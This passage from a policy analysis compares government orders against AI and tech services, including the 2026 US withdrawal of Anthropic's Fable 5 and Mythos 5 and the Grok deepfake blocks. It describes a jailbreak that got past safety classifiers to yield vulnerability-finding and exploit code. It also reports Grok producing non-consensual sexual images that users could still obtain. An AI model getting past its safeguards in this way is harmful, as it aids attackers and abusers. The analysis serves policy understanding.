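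Other changes are easier to credit to the Garante. OpenAI confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT had no system for opting out of training until the Garante intervened. This mattered because the Garante thought training might have involved data about almost anyone in Italy. The Garante also found that OpenAI did not commit to considering age verification until after the April order. The use of Yoti for Italian users alone supports that finding, because a company acting on its own initiative would have had little reason to single out Italy.

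The sceptical reading is strongest on accuracy. ChatGPT returned without a reliable way to correct false statements about people, and the Garante still considered the problem unsolved 18 months later. The sceptical reading is also right about the first age gate, which a child could pass by entering a false date of birth. But it would be wrong to judge the age checks by that gate alone, because stronger ones followed in the autumn.

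The order therefore made OpenAI do more than publish notices, but the changes it had to make before ChatGPT returned were mostly the easy ones. The Garante had reserved the right to take further urgent measures if OpenAI did not properly meet the first seven conditions. When the information campaign fell short, the Garante fined OpenAI instead, and the court annulled both the fine and the requirement to run a replacement campaign.

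## Withdrawing a frontier model: the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from letting foreign nationals use them. Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide that evening, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

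### From the release to the letter

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned at the time that the model's ability to find security flaws made wider distribution too risky, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

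Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's main safeguard as a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

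A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

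The trouble began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers used the jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon reported the findings to the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

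It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the assessment was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. His answer left open whether CAISI had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, according to S&P Global (2026).

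### The 90-minute deadline

Many accounts of that Friday mention a 90-minute deadline, but they disagree about what it applied to. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), links it to the Commerce letter. Reports from the following days put it several hours before the letter. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

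That deadline would have expired at 2:30 pm, before the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, also puts the deadline before the export controls. If the 90 minutes had started when the letter arrived, Anthropic would have had until 6:51 pm and would have missed the deadline by about two hours.

The account of the 1 pm call comes from Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The two accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had, but in both the company left the models running until the letter came.

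The deadline was therefore part of a request that failed. Anthropic acted only after a formal order threatened it with "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. The Commerce Department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, and Legion Legaltech took the question to court on 23 June (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*).

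Anthropic needed an individual licence "until further notice" to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, unless the one in Chicago was a lawful permanent resident.

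Geo-blocking sorts users by location, so it could not separate foreigners from Americans. If Anthropic had blocked every foreign IP address, it would have cut off Americans travelling abroad and kept serving foreigners in the United States. Account records would not have reliably separated the two groups either, since a foreign engineer in Chicago may well have an American phone number and bank card.

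Anthropic said it suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Every foreign user it failed to identify might have exposed it to penalties. With a few weeks' notice, it could perhaps have asked users for passports.

Lutnick seems to have expected this result. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening between Lutnick and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The newspaper attributed the exchange to people familiar with the call. If they remembered it correctly, the worldwide shutdown was the aim and the rule about foreigners was the legal means, since export law gives Commerce no obvious power to stop Americans at home from using an American model.

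The ban was broader than the danger Lutnick named in the letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, but he did not explain how. Anthropic already barred access from China. The ban also covered close allies, and the administration refused a British request for an exemption, according to thezvi.

### How quickly the models went off

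| Eastern time | Event | Distance from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | 3 days before |
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | Government demands their removal within 90 minutes (Anthropic source) | 4 hours 21 minutes before |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Commerce letter reaches Anthropic | – |
| 12 June, 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts notice of the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes after |
| 12 June, 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service posts its own notice | 4 hours 5 minutes after |
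| 12 June, 11:04 pm | The software company Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 hours 43 minutes after |
| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for a list of organisations | 14 days after |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 18 days after |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services | 19 days after |

The public was without Fable 5 for about eighteen and a half days, counted in hours from Anthropic's notice. Spencer Fane's figure of 18 days offline is how long the controls lasted, and Fable 5 came back a day after they ended.

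The evening times come from copies of the companies' service notices, such as IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). A notice can go up a little before or after users lose access, and Axios put the loss of Fable 5 at about 10 pm. The order therefore took effect after three and a half to five hours. OpenAI took about a day to leave Italy in 2023, although it had only one country to block.

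The shutdown also affected people who used the models through other companies. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Notion, which makes a note-taking and document app, had built Fable 5 into its AI assistants. It switched the affected assistants to Opus 4.8, according to its notice in Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

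This speed depended on conditions that might not hold for another order. Users had never held the model weights, so there were no copies to find. Anthropic also complied, although its public statement that night called the order a misunderstanding and objected to the way the government had made it. It could have kept the models running and argued that online access is not an export. Because Anthropic did not do so, the case did not test the government's power to enforce such an order against an unwilling provider.

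Compliance was also less disruptive than "shutdown" suggests. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers lost the newest version but kept the service. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have built products that would run only on it. An order to switch off all of a provider's models after a year of use would give the provider much more reason to resist and leave its customers with nothing to fall back on.

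The relevant interval for security is also longer than three and a half hours. Roughly a day passed between Amazon's warning and the shutdown, and anyone who had found the same jailbreak could have kept using it during that time.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology and former White House "AI czar", gave the government's account on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had imposed the export controls reluctantly, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety.

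Other officials gave a similar account in harsher terms. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, one blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

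Anthropic disputes both parts of Sacks's account. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix a problem. On 12 June, Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and no tester had found one for Fable 5.

Anthropic and administration officials disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block clearly dangerous requests and also some that were probably harmless. A user can therefore get past a classifier with a request that was probably harmless, and Anthropic says Amazon's researchers did only that. Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

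Anthropic tested its claim itself by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could also write code to exploit it. Anthropic named eight of these models, including its small model Haiku 4.5.

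These results make it hard to argue that Amazon had demonstrated a uniquely dangerous ability, but they do not show whether the same jailbreak could have drawn something worse from Fable 5 on a harder task. The government was concerned about Mythos in particular. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not reach Mythos's level and so did not pose the same threat. On that view, a broken safeguard matters even if the first person to bypass it does nothing remarkable with the model.

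thezvi, who thinks the jailbreak was trivial, proposes an experiment that could decide the point. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but weaker models cannot. They would then see whether the jailbreak let Fable 5 do it without hints about where to look. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

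Outside evidence is limited but mostly favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the model had done the kind of work defenders need from it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Moussouris said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so the signatories were probably relying on other people's descriptions of it.

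Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Sacks said had failed. Spencer Fane presents the assessment as CAISI's independent finding, but the public knows of it through Anthropic's announcement.

The claim that Chinese hackers had already used the jailbreak has even less support. Semafor reported that the government suspected this, but the outlet could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the story to a separate incident some weeks earlier.

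Both sides are probably partly right about whether Anthropic refused. The company left Fable 5 online after officials asked it to withdraw the model. But its eventual fix was a newly trained classifier, announced 18 days after the order. Anthropic could not have trained one in the 90 minutes it was given, so its only real option under the demand to "fix it or withdraw it" was to withdraw the model. Even thezvi, who calls the government's case nonsense, says Anthropic should have taken the model down first and argued afterwards.

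Bad relations between the government and Anthropic make the motives for the order harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had any connection to the June order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company.

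### Two weeks to a partial return

Lutnick's letter set no end date, and officials disagreed in public about what would end the controls. Sacks wanted the jailbreak fixed, but on the first night an official had told Axios that the models must stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by changing Fable 5. In mid-June traders on prediction markets put the chance of access returning by 1 July at only about 55 per cent, according to thezvi.

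Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend. On Monday 15 June they met Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and officials at the Commerce Department. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later negotiated with Lutnick in person, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce to ask what the order's legal basis was and how the department distinguished these models from others (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

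On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts the number at around 100. Earlier in June, about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing. The National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, had also lost access under the order.

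Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick's permission covered foreign employees of both the approved organisations and Anthropic. Although the list was short, Commerce approved whole organisations and did not make anyone sort staff by nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Fable 5 stayed off for five more days, until 1 July, although Anthropic had built it to be the safer of the two. Commerce could name the organisations that would use Mythos 5, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended on the safeguards in dispute.

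Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day in its chatbot, coding tools and API. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Many of the Glasswing partners, including those abroad, also waited longer because Anthropic was still coordinating their return with the government.

### The price of return

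The main technical change was the new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide some information, but Anthropic considers it too little to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

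The new classifier flags harmless requests during routine coding and debugging more often than before, and Fable 5 then passes them to Opus 4.8. This made the product somewhat worse for programmers with harmless requests than the version Anthropic had withdrawn.

Lutnick also recorded three commitments in his letter of 30 June, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a fuller list of its own:

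- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research and government testing.
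- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all providers of frontier models.

Anthropic and its industry partners also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure. If the companies and the government had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the finding using the same criteria.

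The conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy were narrower and much clearer than the US terms. The Garante published nine, with deadlines, and all of them concerned ChatGPT. Commerce's order covered two models, but the department obtained promises about models that Anthropic had not yet built. The precise terms remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping them.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases.

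In the prospectus for its stock market flotation, which Reuters saw in October, Anthropic warned investors that similar government action could happen again and could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

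## Stopping part of a service

An authority may object to only one thing a service does, such as a chatbot making one kind of image or driverless cars using one kind of road. An order that stops only that part spares lawful users, but the provider has to be able to separate it from the rest of the service. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so an order about foreign users cut off everyone's access to two models.

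### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available through its own app and website and inside Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it to undress them. Vergnolle puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

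Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, the first country to do so, according to Citizen Digital's *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes*. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, described the block as temporary and preventive (VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*).

Malaysia followed a day later, after its communications regulator had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report bad images (Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today*, 2026). The regulator thought this was inadequate because the risk came from the way the tool worked. It told internet providers to block Grok's website and app (The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*, 2026).

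Both governments therefore blocked a whole chatbot to stop one function. Internet providers could hardly have blocked that function alone, because encryption prevents them from seeing what users ask Grok to do. The blocks were also too narrow in one respect, since neither government blocked X, where the images were spreading.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that this applied to all users, including paying ones. X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Only paying subscribers could make or edit any images through the Grok account on X, and TechSpot mentions reports that the new restriction was easy to bypass.

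The announcement came four days after the first block. By then, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, had also opened an investigation into X, and the scandal was in the news around the world. The blocks may have hastened the change, but they were probably not its only cause.

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. Two days earlier, X's representatives had told the minister that users could no longer make sexually explicit images with it. The regulator relied on these explanations and on X's "initial confirmation", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026).

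Indonesia began restoring access to Grok on 1 February, after a block of about three weeks, based on a letter in which X promised stronger safeguards and limits on certain features. In ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, a senior ministry official calls the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and says that the ministry could block Grok again. Both governments let Grok return because of X's promises and said they would keep checking.

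### Seeking the same change without a block

Brazil had blocked all of X in 2024, but it left Grok running and tested it. In a technical note of 20 January, the country's data protection authority, ANPD (2026), describes trials that its inspectors ran between 9 and 16 January on two websites offering free versions of Grok. The inspectors used photos of a colleague and no images of children.

The inspectors first asked for nude pictures of a named person without uploading a photo. Grok produced blurred images that they could not download, and it did not remove the blur when asked. They then uploaded real photos, and Grok showed the person in different clothes and in an intimate, sexualised setting. A regulator that tried only the first request might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

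The note also describes an assurance that had gone out of date. In an earlier inquiry, X had told the ANPD that Grok's safety risks were minimal, but the safeguards it described covered only text, and Grok could not yet make video or audio at the time. The inspectors now proposed that X stop the sexualised images in every plan, version and mode of Grok, so that it could not satisfy the authority by fixing only one product.

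Brazil's ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer office sent X a joint recommendation. X admitted weaknesses in the tool, but argued that its Brazilian subsidiary, its American parent and xAI were legally separate. It also wanted the authorities to treat the Grok account like any other user, as Dias reports in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (2026). If the authorities had accepted these arguments, their order could have applied to a company that claimed not to control the function.

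On 11 February the three bodies found X's measures insufficient and said the company had not supplied evidence for them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat*. They ordered X to immediately prevent the images. Malaysia had accepted X's confirmation 19 days earlier.

Offlimits, a charity that fights online sexual abuse, took X and xAI to court in the Netherlands. xAI said it had tightened its safeguards in January and could not stop all abuse of its tools (Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images*, 2026). But shortly before the hearing, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of an undressed person. The Amsterdam court found that this raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake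 nudes without consent* (2026).

On 26 March the court barred Grok from generating images that undress people living in the Netherlands unless they have explicitly consented. The penalty for non-compliance is €100,000 a day up to €10 million, a cap reached after 100 days. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that X and xAI must also explain to Offlimits in writing how they have complied. This leaves the checking to Offlimits, which has already found the safeguards failing.

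Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban works worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. This is the winning side's reading, but xAI would still have to either find out each person's home country or stop generating undressed images of anyone without their consent. Stopping this worldwide would deprive few people of anything they had a right to, unlike the shutdown of Fable 5.

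The other European authorities moved more slowly. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In December, Vergnolle still treated the case as an unresolved test of whether the EU could enforce its rules. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its own investigation. An EU-wide ban on AI tools that undress people took effect only at the start of December.

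It is hard to say how well X's changes lasted. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform, though some may have been old. Offlimits provided stronger evidence by making a new image, but its test in Amsterdam does not prove that the function still worked in Kuala Lumpur, where different geo-blocks may have applied.

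### Meta's AI training in Brazil

Brazil's data protection authority had already used a partial order against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July 2024 it told the company to stop training generative AI on personal data from its platforms, while Facebook and Instagram stayed online. The order covered all of Meta's products and also protected people who did not use them, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024).

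Meta had five working days to show that it had complied, after which it faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day, or about $8,820 (Fortune, 2024). If Meta had defied the order until the authority lifted it on 30 August, the fines would have totalled roughly half a million dollars, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The fine alone therefore does little to explain why Meta complied.

Stopping was also fairly easy. A month before the Brazilian order, Meta had paused the same plan in Europe and the UK after 11 data protection authorities objected (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The company could evidently exclude a region's users from training without closing its social networks there. In July it also suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil, which the order did not require.

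Proving compliance was harder. Meta had to file a privacy policy without the section on AI training, along with a declaration that the training had stopped, signed by its data protection officer or another responsible representative. Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* records that the authority rejected Meta's request to reconsider on 10 July but gave it five more working days for the declaration.

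Nobody outside Meta can check which data goes into a training run the way a user can check whether Grok undresses someone. A signed declaration at least names a person who is responsible if it is false. Ronaldo Lemos, of a Rio de Janeiro think tank, objected in the Fortune article that the authority had punished Meta for being the only large technology company to announce clearly, and in advance, what it would do with people's data. If other companies responded by saying less, regulators would find it harder to know which uses to stop.

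The authority lifted the order after 59 days, when it approved a compliance plan. The conditions appear in Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*:

- Meta would notify Facebook and Instagram users about the training.
- It would explain the training more precisely in its privacy notice and banners.
- It would tell people that they could object.
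- It would not train on data from the accounts of under-18s.

Meta began sending the notices on 3 September, by email and in its apps (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users*, 2024). It could then resume training on the data of adults who did not object. The condition on children's data depended on Meta knowing users' ages, and it would appear not to cover a photo of a child on a parent's account.

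### Cruise, Waymo and the use of permits

California requires companies to hold permits to test driverless cars or offer rides in them. On 24 October 2023 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Three weeks earlier, a car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

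The suspension took effect immediately but was partial, because Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel. The DMV's main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless rides had returned to California.

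The order against Waymo, another robotaxi company, was narrower. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) traces the decision to incidents in which three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another, filmed by a driver, tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

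The restriction covers both Waymo's permit for carrying passengers and its permit for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so Waymo cannot keep its empty cars on the freeways by classifying the trips as tests. Its cars can still drive on city streets.

Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although California's order applies only within the state. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance. A car that misreads a construction closure in California may well do the same in Arizona, so a wider pause made sense even where no order required it.

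A permit system settles several questions before anything goes wrong. Companies needed the DMV's permission to operate, so it did not have to search for an old law that fitted the problem. It also had a test to apply, which was whether the cars were safe for the public. The companies had a way to resume full service, too. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, and the freeway restriction on Waymo lasts until the company corrects the problems, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* explains. The US letter to Anthropic included no comparable provision.

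However, requiring a permit does not ensure that a company's repairs work. Safety problems halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026 (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV said that cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures. A regulator that depends on the company's own recordings may also judge a crash on incomplete evidence, as Cruise's case shows.

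### When a partial order can work

A partial order works only if the provider can separate the forbidden part from the rest of the service and the authority can check that it has done so. Both are easy with a ban on robotaxis using freeways, because freeways are on the car's map and any driver who sees a robotaxi on one can photograph it. Sexualised images are more difficult, because many are unlawful due to the lack of consent, and a filter cannot detect that from the image.

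The provider can often avoid this problem by stopping something broader. If xAI switched off all editing of photos of people, users would lose harmless edits too, but an inspector could check the result in minutes. A filter allows more lawful use but lets some abuse through. In an emergency, an authority has good reason to ask for the broader measure first, because it is easier to check, and to allow a filter once it has passed a test.

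Hacking skill in a frontier model is even harder to isolate, because the model uses much the same ability to repair code as to attack it. The authority may get better results by limiting who can use the model than by listing what the model may not do.

| What is to stop | Can the provider separate it? | Who can verify it? | Order that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides on freeways | Yes, by planning other routes | Police and other drivers | Ban on those roads |
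| Training on users' data | Yes for future training, but not for what a model has already learned | The provider, unless the regulator can inspect its records | Ban with a right of inspection |
| Sexualised images of real people | Only partly with a filter, but fully by switching off photo editing and generation of people | Anyone with access, by testing | Broad switch-off until a filter passes a test |
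| Use by foreign nationals | Only with identity checks | The provider, from its records | Time to check identities, or a list of approved customers |
| Help with hacking | Only partly | Specialist testers | Access for approved customers only, or suspension of the model |

An authority that doubts that the provider can separate the forbidden part can also write a fallback into the order. The Amsterdam court did this by barring xAI from offering Grok on X while xAI violates the ban on undressing people in images. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a stricter condition, under which the bar lasts as long as anyone can exploit Grok to make illegal content. Since xAI says it cannot prevent all abuse, that condition could keep Grok off X indefinitely. Grok's own app and website would stay open, and xAI would face only the daily penalty for them.

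## When the provider refuses: orders to app stores and networks

A daily fine works only if the authority can collect it. A provider with no office or money in the country can ignore an order, so the authority may turn to app stores and network operators, which usually have both. India did this when it banned TikTok and 58 other apps in June 2020, as did Brazil when it blocked the social network X in August 2024. TikTok cooperated with the ban while X fought the block, so the two cases help show how much a provider's refusal matters.

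### What each intermediary can do

An app store can hide an app from customers in one country within hours. The store uses the country of the customer's account, so people with foreign accounts can still download the app. Android users can also install it from outside the store. Installed copies stop receiving updates but still work, so an authority usually needs the provider or network operators to act as well.

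Internet providers in Brazil do most of their blocking through DNS. Anatel, the country's telecoms regulator, describes the process in *Guia sobre Bloqueio de Sites, Aplicativos e Conteúdos na Internet*, a guide for judges and prosecutors. Anatel passes court orders to the providers and can test whether a block works, but it has no equipment to block sites itself. Each provider has to change the settings of its own resolvers. Anatel asks judges to send lists of domain names as text files or spreadsheets because providers struggle to work from images.

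Anatel recommends that judges also address their orders to public DNS resolvers, such as Google's and Cloudflare's, when evasion is likely. It suggests that judges let police or prosecutors add domain names without a new ruling, in case the blocked site moves to a new one.

Internet providers can change a resolver's settings quickly, but not all do so promptly. After the EU banned several Russian media outlets in 2022, some Austrian providers took months to block certain domain names that German providers were already blocking, according to *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024). The EU had specified those names months in advance.

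Blocking can be uneven even within one company. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested more than 59,000 Russian resolvers over two weeks in April 2024. At the provider ER-Telecom, every resolver blocked the study-help site Course Hero, but only 14 per cent blocked the site of Llama, Meta's AI model. These are shares of resolvers, not users, but they suggest that two customers of the same company could get different results.

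An IP block also stops people who have switched resolvers, but Anatel advises against it as a general rule, partly because hundreds of sites can share one address.

Payment companies can stop a provider from collecting money, but this does not directly cut off users. When Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, the site stayed online. A chatbot's subscribers would lose the paid version when their next payment failed, and people using the free version would not be affected.

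A hosting company can take down the whole service. Amazon chose to stop hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, without a government order, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. The provider of a large AI model might take longer to return, since it would have to find many specialised chips. But a government can force a hosting company to act only if the company has something to lose in that country.

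### India's ban on TikTok and 58 other apps

The Indian government announced its ban on TikTok and 58 other apps on 29 June 2020, in the press release *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps which are prejudicial to sovereignty* (PIB, 2020). The list also included the messaging app WeChat, the UC Browser and the fashion retailer Shein. The ban covered computers as well as phones, so removing the apps from app stores would not have been enough to enforce it.

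The IT ministry acted under section 69A, citing the "emergent nature of threats". It later told parliament, in *Ban on Mobile Apps* (MeitY, 2020), that the Home Ministry had requested the block and supplied the information that the apps were stealing users' data. The IT ministry refused to give further details, citing national security. The apps were Chinese, and the ban came two weeks after a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers, but the press release does not mention China.

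By the next morning TikTok had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Indian stores. Its head in India, Nikhil Gandhi, said the company was complying and that officials had invited it to respond. The telecoms department also told internet providers to block the apps. By the evening of 30 June, people who already had TikTok on their phones saw a notice about the government's order instead of videos. The app had about 200 million users in India, and most of them lost access to it within a day.

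Some of the other apps took longer to disappear. Google said on 2 July, three days after the order, that it had temporarily blocked those still available in its Indian store.

TikTok itself stopped serving Indian users, so the case does not show how well the app stores and networks could have enforced the order alone. Without the company's help, installed copies would have kept working on any network that was slow to block them. TikTok had good reasons to cooperate. India was one of its largest markets, and its owner, ByteDance, employed more than 2,000 people there. The order was also interim, as the law firm Linklaters noted at the time, so TikTok could hope to be allowed back if it complied.

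In January 2021, after considering the companies' answers to its questions, the ministry told TikTok and the others that the ban was now permanent. ByteDance announced within days that it would cut its Indian workforce. Users noticed no difference because the app had already been off for seven months. But the government had given up some of its leverage over the company, since a provider with few local staff and no prospect of returning has little reason to keep cooperating.

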